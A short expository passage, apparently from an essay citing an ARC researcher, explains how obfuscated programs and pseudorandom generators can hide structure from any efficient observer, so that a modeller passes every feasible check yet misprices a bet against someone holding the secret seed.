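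Some connections may be impossible to find with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's researcher notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. Similarly, a generator can turn a short secret seed into a billion bits that look independent to anyone without the seed. A modeller who gives each bit its own root variable will pass every check they have the compute to run, but will still misprice a bet with someone who knows the seed.
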